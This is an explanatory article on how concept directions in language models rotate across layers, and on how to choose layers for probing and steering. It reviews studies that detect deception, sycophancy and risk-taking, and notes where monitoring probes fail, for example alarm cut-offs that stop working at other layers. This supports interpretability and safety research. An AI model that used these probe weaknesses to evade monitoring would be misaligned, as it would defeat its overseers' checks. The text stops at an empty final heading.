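# How concept directions change across a model's layers, and how to choose a layer to probe or steer

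## Concept directions, layers and the two uses of a layer

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's internal activations along which texts with some property differ from texts without it. The property might be the truth of a statement, the sentiment of a review or the dishonesty of a reply. Researchers use these vectors to detect the property while the model runs, and to strengthen or weaken it by editing the activations. Both uses require choosing a layer. The model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each produces its own activations, so a vector that separates honest from deceptive replies at layer 12 may not do so at layer 20.

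### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. From then on it keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, which has a few thousand entries in a mid-sized model. Each layer, or block, has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each token separately. Both parts take the current vector as input and add their output to it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $u_\ell$ is everything that layer adds, then

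$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell .$$

*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models represent truth, writes the same step as two additions, first attention and then the MLP. The activation at any depth therefore equals the embedding plus the sum of all updates so far, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. The exact formula varies somewhat between architectures, depending on where a model rescales ("normalizes") its vectors and whether attention and the MLP act in sequence or in parallel (*Representation of syntax in LLMs*, 2026).

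We can expect a direction to last because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, which leaves the old content in place by default. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the Anthropic paper that established this picture, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) held that information stays where a layer wrote it until a later layer actively deletes it. They also saw some neurons and attention heads that appeared to do this by reading a piece of content and writing its negative back, which clears space for something else. That space is scarce, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so there is pressure to delete old content.

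Elhage and colleagues also concluded from this structure that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. Individual entries of the vector therefore have no special meaning, and a concept need not line up with any one of them, which is why researchers look for directions. All layers of one model share the same stream, however, so it makes sense to compare a vector from layer 12 with one from layer 20.

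### Estimating a direction and comparing two of them

The simplest estimate is the mean-difference direction. A researcher collects examples with the concept and examples without it, averages the activations of each group at one layer, and subtracts:

$$d_\ell = \mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-} .$$

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for deception with matched pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same truncated factual sentence, but the system prompt declares the assistant honest in one and deceptive in the other. The subtraction cancels whatever the two members share.

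Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the update rule carries over to this direction. The mean difference after a layer equals the mean difference before it plus the mean difference in what the layer added:

$$d_\ell = d_{\ell-1} + (\bar u_\ell^{+} - \bar u_\ell^{-}) .$$

The layer turns the direction unless it adds roughly the same thing to both groups, or the difference it adds points along the old direction.

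A linear probe takes more work. It is a classifier that a researcher trains on the activations while the model itself stays frozen. For a yes-or-no label the usual form is logistic regression,

$$p(\text{concept} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The weight vector $w$ is then a concept direction too, though usually not the same one as $d_\ell$, because training is free to settle on any vector that separates the examples.

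The standard measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Intuition from two or three dimensions misleads here. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so a cosine of 0.3 is far from identity but also far from chance. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared the mean-difference direction with the probe's weights at each layer of a 28-layer model. Each separated the classes almost perfectly at every depth, yet their cosine averaged only about 0.85. A comparison across layers should therefore use the same estimation method at both, and even then sampling noise lowers the cosine somewhat.

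Most recent work uses AUROC to measure how well a direction separates the classes. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a perfectly inverted ranking gives 0. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because accuracy needs a cut-off score, and a cut-off that suits one kind of probe or dataset does not suit another. However, AUROC does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount, so a probe can keep an AUROC of 1 at a new layer even though its old cut-off for raising an alarm has become useless.

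### A concept that moves without getting lost

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, and let $c$ be 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent. At some layer the activation is $(c, 0)$, so the mean-difference direction is $(2, 0)$ and a probe along it separates the two cases perfectly. The table shows four vectors the next layer might add.

| The layer adds | New activation | New mean-difference direction | Cosine with the old direction | AUROC of the old probe | AUROC of a newly fitted probe |
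|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $(c, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0, c)$ | $(c, c)$ | $(2, 2)$ | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| $(-c, c)$ | $(0, c)$ | $(0, 2)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $(-2c, 0)$ | $(-c, 0)$ | $(-2, 0)$ | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With an update of $(-c, c)$, the concept is perfectly decodable before and after the layer, but along perpendicular directions. The layer only has to read the first entry, write its negative back to clear it, and put a copy in the second. Elhage and colleagues suspected that real models do this kind of clearing. Information about a concept can therefore persist even when its direction does not. The usual plot of probe accuracy against depth, with a new probe at each layer, tests only whether the information persists, and would be a flat line at 1 for every row of the table.

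A falling cosine does not by itself mean that an old probe has stopped working. With the update of $(0, c)$, the direction turns by 45 degrees, but the old probe works as well as before because the layer adds a second copy of the concept and leaves the original unchanged.

### Reading at a layer and steering at a layer

To read at a layer is to compute a score from the activation there and leave the model untouched. The layer where a probe does this is the reading layer. Steering changes the activation while the model runs. At the steering layer the researcher adds a multiple of some vector $v$,

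$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

and the remaining layers carry on from the altered state. The strength $\alpha$ can be negative, which pushes away from the concept.

Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. With $\hat v$ for $v$ scaled to length 1,

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v .$$

For $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat v = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The operation gives the same result for $v$ and $-v$, as *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) notes. In that paper's experiment, removing a sentiment direction from three language models lowered their accuracy at judging sentiment, whereas removing random directions did not.

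Yu and colleagues add their truth vector at one layer but ablate it at every layer, as is common. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) explains that after an ablation at a single layer, later layers can write the component back. In that study, Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, responded to 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests with a clarifying question instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali took the mean difference between the two kinds of request at layer 40, just before the model began its reply, and added it at that layer on 50 held-out requests. As $\alpha$ went from −12 to +12, the share of clarifying questions rose from 0% to 86%, compared with 40% without steering. The stream's typical length at that layer was about 12, so the largest additions were about as long as the vector they were added to. Ablating the same vector at all 80 layers cut the clarifying questions from 21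 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data. In the other half, ablating a vector fitted on the first half cut them from 23 of 50 to 5. A random direction left the rate essentially unchanged.

Ablating one fixed vector at every layer assumes that the vector represents the same concept throughout, or at least that ablation removes the concept before a layer moves it to another direction. In the two-entry example with the update $(-c, c)$, zeroing the first entry before the layer removes the concept, because the layer has nothing left to copy, but zeroing it after the layer has no effect, because the update has already made that entry zero.

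Reading requires that a linear classifier can pick out the information at a layer, while steering requires that later layers respond to a change along the chosen direction. In the same example, Jalal-Kamali's probes were about equally accurate from layer 36 to layer 76, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer layer 40. The reason to prefer it was that half the network came after it and could respond to the change.

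Bajwa and Poesio chose the reading and steering layers separately in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They picked the reading layer by AUROC and steered at the five consecutive layers where an added vector most changed the model's own yes-or-no verdict about a transcript. The choices overlapped for deception, which they read at layer 12 and steered at layers 11 to 15. However, they read sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the facts) best at layer 19 and the recognition of high-stakes situations best at layer 20, but steered both at layers 6 to 10.

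### Layer numbers and token positions

"Layer 20" refers to different vectors in different papers. Much of the field extracts activations with Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its documentation page for a model with 80 layers by default, *Hy3-preview* (Hugging Face, 2026), describes the list of hidden states as one entry for the embeddings plus one for each layer, or 81 in total. Entry 0 is the embedding, before any layer has acted. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system for catching harmful replies as the model writes them, uses the same count, so hidden state $\ell$ is the output of block $\ell - 1$, with blocks counted from zero. Layer 20 in *TRACE* is therefore the output of the twentieth block. Yu and colleagues label the stream by the layer it is about to enter, so their layer 20 is the output of the nineteenth block. In a paper that counts blocks from zero and records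 their outputs, layer 20 is the output of the twenty-first block. Some studies also record the stream between attention and the MLP, which roughly doubles the number of recording points.

An error of one block can matter. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), steering directions from four models had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the corresponding directions two layers away.

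Comparing layers between models requires relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. In the same risk-taking study, layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B. Some researchers instead count layers from zero and divide by the number of layers minus one.

Every token has its own residual stream, so identifying an activation requires a token position as well as a layer. A probe can read the last token, average over many tokens, or learn how much weight to give each position. The best choice depends partly on the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared these options on true and false statements in three sizes of Qwen2.5. The last token gave the lowest error with 100 labelled examples, and learned weights did with 10,000. The choice also depends on where the evidence is in the text. Probes on the last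 token did best on Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, where the replies share a template and differ mainly in the final words. For high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread out, probes that used every token did best on new data.

Layer and token position also interact. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on all layers at once and measured which layer received the most weight. In Mistral-7B, this was layer 19 for the first token the model generated and layer 14 for the last token of the entity. A direction also depends on the token position where it was fitted. When *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied directions fitted at the last token to every token of a text and kept the highest score, detection got worse in every case.

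### From image classifiers to language models

Probing every layer of a network goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. Their models classified images. In ResNet-50, a network with residual additions much like a transformer's, the error of a probe fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 on the raw image to 0.31 after the last block. They saw an apparent paradox in this, because a deeper layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layers before it. Their answer was that the network rearranges information into a form that a linear classifier can use. (A single token's vector in a language model can gain information with depth, since attention imports it from other tokens.)

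In language models, unlike in Alain and Bengio's 2016 networks, the best layer is often an intermediate one. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the activations of every layer on 32 text tasks. In nearly every task some intermediate layer, often one near the middle, beat the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, found the best depth between 50% and 70% in nine language models. They offer a plausible explanation for the difference from the 2016 results. Alain and Bengio's networks had one task, and training pushed the last layer to be good at exactly that task, whereas nothing similar keeps a general-purpose model's most broadly useful features at the end. Both newer studies used general text tasks, so their results are only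 a rough guide for safety concepts. Bajwa and Poesio's three reading layers, all in one model, ranged from 38% to 63% of its depth.

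## How to measure whether a direction changes between layers

To measure how a concept's direction changes between layers, a researcher estimates the direction at every layer from the same examples, computes the cosine between the directions for every pair of layers, tests each layer's probe on every other layer, and compares the results with what noise and chance alone would give. This takes little compute because the model has to process each example only once, and the remaining calculations use saved activations.

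### One direction per layer

Comparing a concept's direction between layers requires using the same examples, token position and estimation method at every layer. The direction is estimated separately at each layer. Henry (2026) therefore cautions in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, a study of concept directions in 29 models, that "rotation" means a difference between independent estimates, not the observed movement of a vector.

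The measured drift also depends on which examples the researcher picks. In *Spectral Principal Paths*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of texts that differ in one concept and found the direction along which the pairs' activations differ most. They compared this direction at neighboring layers in four models, first with varied texts and then with texts that all began with the same long prefix. The prefix lowered the average cosine by 0.06 to 0.09 in the same models. Part of this drop may be due to the longer texts, but varied examples are still the safer choice.

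### The cosine matrix

With a direction $d_\ell$ for each layer, the cosine matrix has the entries

$$C_{\ell m} = \cos(d_\ell, d_m).$$

A model with 32 layers has 496 distinct pairs of layers. If the direction turns steadily, the high similarities form a narrow band along the diagonal of the layer-by-layer grid, because only nearby layers have similar directions. If the direction stays the same across several consecutive layers, the high similarities form a square block.

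*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared probes from different layers that predicted how strongly a model prefers one option to another. The probes from layers 2 to 17 formed one loosely aligned group, and those from layers 29 to 59 formed another. Within the later group, every pair of probes had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and probes from adjacent layers had at least 0.8. An average over neighboring layers would have hidden the break between the two groups.

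Many papers report absolute cosines, which count a complete reversal as no rotation. Henry acknowledges this but defends the practice, arguing that the sign of a mean difference depends only on which class the researcher calls positive. That is true at one layer, but a comparison across layers uses the same labels throughout, so a change of sign is a real change, and a probe that classifies every example correctly at one layer would get every example wrong after the reversal. Absolute values make more sense for Tian and colleagues, whose method returns vectors with an arbitrary sign. Even then, a researcher can flip vectors where necessary so that each points from the average negative example toward the average positive one, and report signed cosines.

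The matrix should use only differences between classes. Activations have a large component that all texts share, which makes raw activations and class averages look alike whatever they encode. For example, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average of the activations that led to the right answer for a question had a cosine of 0.89 with the average of those that did not. Averages of successful activations from two different questions still had a cosine of 0.83. Subtracting one class average from the other removes the shared component.

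### The transfer matrix

For the second matrix, the researcher trains a probe at layer $\ell$ and applies it unchanged to held-out activations from layer $m$:

$$T_{\ell m} = \text{AUROC of the probe from layer } \ell \text{ on activations from layer } m.$$

The diagonal holds each probe's score at its own layer. An off-diagonal entry is hard to interpret without $T_{mm}$, the score of a probe trained at the target layer. If both scores are low, linear probes cannot detect the concept at that layer, wherever they were trained.

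Besides taking the cosine between two layers' probe vectors, you can test transfer, meaning how well a probe trained at one layer predicts at another. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a matrix for each measure, and the two agree. Any probe from layer 26 onward predicted well at all the other layers in that range, but transfer failed between the early and late halves of the network.

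When the classes are far apart, a probe with a low cosine to the best direction often still has a high AUROC. Suppose that activations scatter equally in all directions around their class average, and that the two averages lie $k$ standard deviations apart. A probe with cosine $c$ to the best direction then separates the averages by $ck$ standard deviations, and its AUROC is $\Phi(ck/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $k = 6$, a probe with a cosine of 0.5 still has an AUROC of 0.98. With $k = 1.5$, the same cosine gives only 0.70, compared with 0.86 for the best probe.

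In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared models rather than layers and found that a direction can rotate with little effect on probe performance. Further training had turned the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of 0.96 to 0.82). When probes trained on the original models were applied to the further-trained ones, their AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the same set of prompts, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set not used in training.

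A high cosine does not guarantee that a direction will transfer between layers, because activations vary more along some directions than others. For example, a stream might have two entries, $(c, n)$, where $c$ is 1 or −1 for the concept and $n$ is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 10. The next layer removes the noise and writes a second copy of the concept, giving $(c, c)$. The mean differences, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, have a cosine of 0.71. The early direction works perfectly at the later layer, but the later direction picks up the noise at the early layer and gets an AUROC of 0.56. The cosine matrix cannot show this difference because it is symmetric. Even a direction with a cosine of 0.95 to the early one would reach an AUROC of only 0.67 at the early layer if the rest of it lay along the noisy entry.

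Transfer cannot reveal rotation when every score is close to 1. The table lists the likely combinations of results, assuming a freshly trained probe works at both layers.

| Cosine | Transfer AUROC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The direction persists |
| Moderate or low | High | The old component remains and the model has added others, or the classes are far apart |
| High | Low | The part of the vector that changed picks up strong unrelated variation |
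| Near 0 | Near 0.5 | The concept has moved, or one of the estimates is mostly noise |
| Strongly negative | Near 0 | The sign has reversed |

Activations tend to grow with depth. Tian and colleagues found that individual examples changed more from one layer to the next toward the later layers. Raw projections onto a fixed direction can therefore rise with depth even when the classes separate no better. If the gap between class averages grows from 2 to 20 but the spread within each class also grows tenfold, separation has not improved. Dividing the gap by that spread corrects for this. AUROC needs no such correction, but it does not test the probe's original cut-off, so anyone who plans to move a deployed probe should also compute a matrix of accuracies at that cut-off.

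### How small rotations compound

Neighboring layers usually have similar directions, which can suggest more stability than there is. If each layer keeps a cosine of 0.95 with the one before and turns the vector in a fresh, unrelated direction, the cosines multiply. After twenty layers

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

an angle of 69 degrees. If the layers instead kept turning the vector in the same plane, the angles would add. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of 18 degrees, so the direction would be perpendicular to the original after five layers and reversed after ten.

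Tian and colleagues derive a bound for each case. If each layer turns the vector by an angle $\epsilon$, $L$ layers can turn it by at most $L\epsilon$, but independent turns behave like a random walk and produce a total of about $\sqrt{L}\,\epsilon$. For a 32-layer model that turns a direction by 5.7 degrees per layer, the worst case is 182 degrees and the random walk gives 32 degrees. They call the random-walk figure consistent with the stability they observed. Multiplying cosines gives about 31 degrees, which is close to the random-walk estimate. The two methods differ more for larger steps because the square-root rule treats the sphere of possible directions as flat. For twenty steps of 18 degrees, the square-root rule gives 81 degrees and multiplying cosines gives 69.

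The steps in their own data were much larger than 5.7 degrees. The average cosine between neighboring layers was 0.85 in Llama 3.1 8B and ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 across the four models, or 28 to 38 degrees per layer. If the turns were independent, a cosine of 0.85 per step would shrink to less than 0.01 over the 31 steps of a 32-layer model, which is no better than chance. A high cosine between neighbors is therefore weak evidence that a direction persists over many layers. The direction may still persist to the last layer, because successive turns may partly undo each other, and sampling noise lowers every neighboring cosine without accumulating in the true direction. A researcher who wants to know whether the directions at layers 10 and 30 are similar has to compare them directly.

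### The noise floor

Two estimates of the same direction rarely have a cosine of exactly 1, because each contains sampling noise. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, a study of how to get stable directions from linear probes, split an estimate into a part of length $a$ along the true direction and a part of length $s$ perpendicular to it. The cosine between the estimate and the truth is then

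$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + s^2}}.$$

In thousands of dimensions, the noise in one estimate is almost perpendicular to the noise in another from different data. The cosine between the two estimates is therefore about

$$r = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + s^2},$$

the square of the first expression. This $r$ is the reliability of the estimate, or the noise floor at that layer. Researchers can measure it even though they never see the true direction.

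The same reasoning applies to two layers with reliabilities $r_\ell$ and $r_m$. Noise shrinks the cosine between their true directions by $\sqrt{r_\ell r_m}$, so dividing by that factor undoes the effect:

$$c_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{c_{\text{measured}}}{\sqrt{r_\ell\, r_m}}.$$

Suppose the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 and the measured cosine is 0.45. The factor is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$, so the corrected cosine is $0.45 / 0.67 \approx 0.67$. Two layers with identical true directions would have produced a measured cosine of about 0.67, so the baseline for the measured 0.45 is 0.67 rather than 1.

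The correction requires the noise at the two layers to be independent, which it isn't when both directions are estimated from the same examples. If the positive examples happen to be about sport more often than the negative ones, that difference becomes part of the mean difference at one layer, and the residual stream carries it to the next. This raises the measured cosine, so the corrected value can be too high, sometimes above 1. To avoid this, we can split the examples at random into halves A and B, estimate a direction from each half at every layer, and compare half A's direction at one layer with half B's at the other. In the resulting matrix, the diagonal compares the two halves at the same layer and gives the noise floor, and the correction can be applied to the off-diagonal entries. Related texts, such as the two members of a matched pair, should stay in the same half. Averaging over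 several random splits makes the result steadier.

Some published stability figures are higher than a split-half comparison would give. Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the examples each time, so any two fits shared about 80% of their data. Their test is still useful for comparing methods. Their regularized logistic probe and xRFM, a more elaborate nonlinear method, had nearly the same average accuracy at the best layer (87.4% and 87.1%). But in the six combinations of model and dataset where they tested stability, the logistic probe's refits had average cosines of 0.87 to 0.98, while xRFM's had only 0.73 to 0.83. A cosine matrix of xRFM directions would therefore appear to show more drift, even if the concept's direction were the same in every layer. Henry reports a noise floor of 0.970 for mean differences, so noise explains little of the rotation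 in that study.

Early layers need the correction most. Let $S$ be the distance between the class averages divided by the overall spread within the classes, the separation score that Henry uses. For a mean difference from $n$ unpaired examples per class, with noise spread over many dimensions, the reliability works out to roughly

$$r \approx \frac{S^2}{S^2 + 2/n}.$$

With 100 examples per class, the reliability is 0.93 at a separation of 0.5 but only 0.33 at a separation of 0.1. At a layer where the model has barely begun to represent the concept, the estimate is mostly noise and has a low cosine with every other layer, which looks like a large early rotation. Using 1,000 examples per class raises the reliability at a separation of 0.1 to 0.83. If the reliability stays close to zero, dividing by it produces erratic values, and the result for that layer should be reported as unknown.

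### Random baselines

The opposite reference point is the value expected from unrelated directions. For random vectors in $d$ dimensions, the average absolute cosine is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.012, slightly below the root-mean-square value of 0.016, and 95% of random pairs fall between −0.031 and 0.031. For transfer, random directions have an average AUROC of 0.5, but individual ones can differ from that, so it is worth sampling a few hundred to see the range.

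This baseline is easy to beat. The residual stream carries nearly everything forward to some extent, so almost any direction at one layer will resemble its counterpart at the next by more than 0.012. To find out how much similarity comes for free, a researcher can shuffle the labels once, keep the shuffled labels at every layer, and recompute the cosine matrix from the same examples. The arbitrary groups have no concept in common, and any similarity between their mean differences reflects how well the stream preserves an accidental difference. (Between independent halves of the data, shuffled labels should give cosines near zero.)

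Measuring directions for unrelated concepts, such as topic or language, also helps show whether a change is specific to one concept. If a truth direction and a dozen unrelated ones all turn by 60 degrees between layers 10 and 20, the rotation is not specific to truth. *Beyond Fixed Directions* lists the lack of such a comparison as a limitation of its own results. At each layer, it compared a model's mean-difference direction for telling reasoning questions from factual ones before and after reinforcement learning, and found an average cosine of only 0.45. Without directions for other concepts, one cannot tell whether training turned this direction in particular or rearranged the whole space.

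### Probe weights and mean differences

Both matrices depend on what the researcher takes the concept direction to be. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained 150 probes to tell their successful states from their failed ones, covering 25 tasks at three late layers in each of two models. They compared each probe's weights with its activation pattern,

$$p = \mathrm{Cov}(h)\, w,$$

which describes how activations change, on average, as the probe's score rises. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern was almost the same vector as the class-mean difference, with a median cosine of 0.99.

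The study's explanation comes from Haufe and colleagues, who in 2014 warned brain-imaging researchers against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal is. A classifier may put weight on an entry that contains no signal, just to cancel noise. Suppose the activation is $(c + n,\ n/3)$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is noise that appears in both entries. The mean difference is $(2, 0)$, since only the first entry changes with the concept. The best weights are $(1, -3)$, because subtracting three times the second entry leaves exactly $c$. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.32, close to the values in the study. Both vectors are correct, but the mean difference gives the direction in which the concept moves the activation, while the weights give the best way to read the concept from it. Multiplying $(1, -3)$ by the covariance matrix gives a vector in the direction of the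 mean difference. This holds exactly for any probe fitted by least squares, so the 0.99 is largely a consequence of algebra, not a separate discovery about language models.

The probe weights were also less stable than the mean differences. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and recorded the cosine between the least similar pair. The median was 0.82 and 0.84 for weights in the two models, but 0.99 for mean differences. One reason is that many weight vectors can fit the same data. Gao and colleagues checked 28 layers on six datasets, and in 152 of the 168 cases they found a boundary that classified every training example correctly. When one such boundary exists, there are generally infinitely many, and which one the probe learns depends on details of the training procedure.

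*Beyond Fixed Directions*, from August 2026, found much closer agreement, with an average cosine of 0.85 between probe weights and mean difference. Differences in the amount of data and in how easily the classes separate could explain the gap. That paper had 400 examples in 1,024 dimensions, too few for a probe to learn much about which noise to cancel. Mehrafarin and Konstas had about 70,000 states per task and layer in Llama before balancing the classes, although states from one chain of reasoning are far from independent. The classes in the August study were also so easy to separate that the mean difference alone reached an AUROC of 1.00 at its best layer, which left nothing to gain by cancelling noise. The probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged only 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen at the middle of their three layers.

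Strong regularization, which penalizes large weights, can also keep the probe near the mean difference, because the first training step from zero weights goes in that direction when the classes are balanced. Standardization moves the probe away from it. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided each entry by its standard deviation before training, and converting the weights back to the original scale divides by it again, which favors entries that vary little. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

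The mean difference is the better default for measuring drift with the cosine matrix, because probe weights can turn between two layers when only the noise has changed and the model still writes the concept along the same direction. The transfer matrix should use whichever probe the researcher plans to deploy. Results from mean differences and probe weights are not interchangeable, and the gap between the two vectors can vary with depth. *Beyond Fixed Directions* reports that their cosine was 0.99 at layer 1, fell to about 0.73 near layer 15 and recovered to between 0.85 and 0.89 in the late layers. Comparing a mean difference from layer 1 with probe weights from layer 15 would therefore show a rotation partly caused by the change of method.

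## Which concept directions persist and which rotate

Some concept directions become unrecognizable within eight layers, while others stay similar across half of a network. These findings all come from studies of concepts that researchers chose in advance. The studies used different concepts, models and estimation methods, and compared layers different distances apart, so their results can conflict without any of them being wrong.

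### Rotation in 17 concepts and 29 models

The broadest evidence for rotation comes from version 2 of *Geometric Evolution Maps* (August 2026). Henry studied 17 concepts in 29 base models (models without chat training) with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts include grammatical ones such as negation, tones such as sarcasm and formality, and safety concerns such as deception and exfiltration (the unauthorized transfer of data). For nearly every concept, Henry took 250 matched pairs of passages written by language models and computed the mean difference at the last token after each layer.

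Henry then divided the network's depth into regions, separately for each concept and model. Plotted against depth, the separation score (the gap between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes) often has several peaks, and Henry cut the curve into regions at the low points between them. Henry interprets each region as a stretch of layers where the model assembles the concept. A concept has 2.21 regions on average. *Geometric Evolution Maps* takes these regions from an earlier paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which treats separation and direction as independent, so the classes can be far apart while the direction is still rotating, or close together while it holds steady.

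For each region, Henry computed the absolute cosine between the directions at its first and last layers, then averaged over the concept's regions. Across the 493 combinations of concept and model, these averages had a mean of 0.285, with 91.5% below 0.5 and 15.4% below 0.1. The model averages ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B, and all 17 concepts averaged well below 0.5. In version 2, Henry withdrew several claims, including some about which layer to probe, but kept this result.

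The noise floor of 0.970, an average over seven models, is far higher. But Henry measured it at the layer where separation peaks, and estimates are most reliable there. Estimates at the first layer of a region are noisier. The regions cover the whole network, so every concept's first region starts at the model's first layer, where the last token has had only one chance to gather information from the rest of the passage.

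For noise alone to explain the measured cosine of 0.285, the estimated direction at the start of a region would need a reliability as low as about 0.08, assuming a reliability of 0.97 at the end. That is conceivable at the first layer for a hard concept, but unlikely for later regions, which start at layers where the model has already partly separated the classes. With a starting reliability of 0.5, the noise floor would be about 0.70 and the corrected cosine 0.41. Henry also expects a proper measurement to narrow the gap without closing it.

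The noise floor also depends on the model, so a floor measured in one model family may not hold for another. In Gemma-2-2b it was only 0.760, even though a trained probe could separate the classes almost perfectly. Henry estimates that this model needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable mean difference.

A second limit is that the average depends on how finely Henry divides the layers into regions. Wider regions leave more room for rotation, and a region's cosine had a correlation of −0.53 with its number of layers. Cutting the same curve into more regions would therefore raise the average. Giving all 1,091 regions equal weight, instead of first averaging within each concept and model, also raises it, from 0.285 to 0.342. Of the 493 combinations of concept and model, 113 have only one region, so their cosine compares the network's first layer with its last. Henry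 did not test other settings for finding the regions. The average of 0.285 is good evidence that large rotations are common, but the cosine between two particular layers of a model, such as 12 and 20, may differ from it.

The largest change in a single layer is a better measure in this respect, because it hardly depends on the width of the region (a correlation of −0.07). It averaged 0.380, measured as one minus the absolute cosine, which corresponds to an absolute cosine of 0.62, or a turn of about 52 degrees.

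Henry describes the direction at the end of a region as settled, based on its cosine with the direction one layer later. This cosine averaged 0.828 in the 598 regions that have a later layer. The paper also gives an average of 0.906, but that includes 493 regions that end at the last layer, where the calculation compares a direction with itself. The 0.828 average is higher than the typical cosine between neighboring layers inside a region, but it compares directions only one layer apart. Henry did not measure whether the settled direction lasts until the model's output.

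### Risk-taking directions and the distance between layers

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, from October 2026, shows how fast similarity falls with distance between layers, which Henry's regions do not show because they vary in width. The researchers used nine methods to build steering directions for risk-taking in four chat models with 28 to 34 layers. Some methods contrasted instructions to take or avoid risks in a card game, others contrasted the model's own bold and cautious choices, and the rest used descriptions of risk-seeking people or broad personality profiles. The researchers then compared each direction with its versions at other layers, using every second layer in the middle of the network.

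The absolute cosine between directions fell from about 0.5 when they were two layers apart to nearly the value for random vectors when they were eight layers apart. This held in all four models and for every family of methods. Sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain the decline, because it should lower the cosine roughly as much at two layers as at eight.

The decline is about what unrelated turns would produce, since eight layers contain four two-layer steps and $0.5^4 \approx 0.06$. The rate also agrees with Henry's data, where the average rotation per layer inside a region was 0.295. That leaves a cosine of about 0.7 between neighboring layers and, if the turns are unrelated, about 0.5 after two layers. Because the two studies used different texts and mostly different models, their agreement makes the rate near the middle of a network more credible than either study would alone.

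One direction in the risk-taking study hardly followed this pattern. To build it, the researchers told the model to adopt a bold or a cautious persona, had it write 120 responses in each role, and averaged the activations over the responses. Even between layers 14 to 16 apart, about half the network, this persona direction had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 with itself. The researchers describe it as the only one that comes close to being a single direction across layers.

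Most of the other methods use the activation at a single token, and some relied on very few examples, such as the direction built from direct commands, which used eight rounds of the card game per side. The persona direction averages over whole responses, which removes much of the variation between tokens, so it may be more stable because it is a better estimate. It may also capture something different, such as a tone that runs through an entire response. The comparison does not separate these explanations, but it shows that a "risk-taking" direction can rotate quickly or slowly in the same model, depending on how the direction is built.

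### Directions that persist

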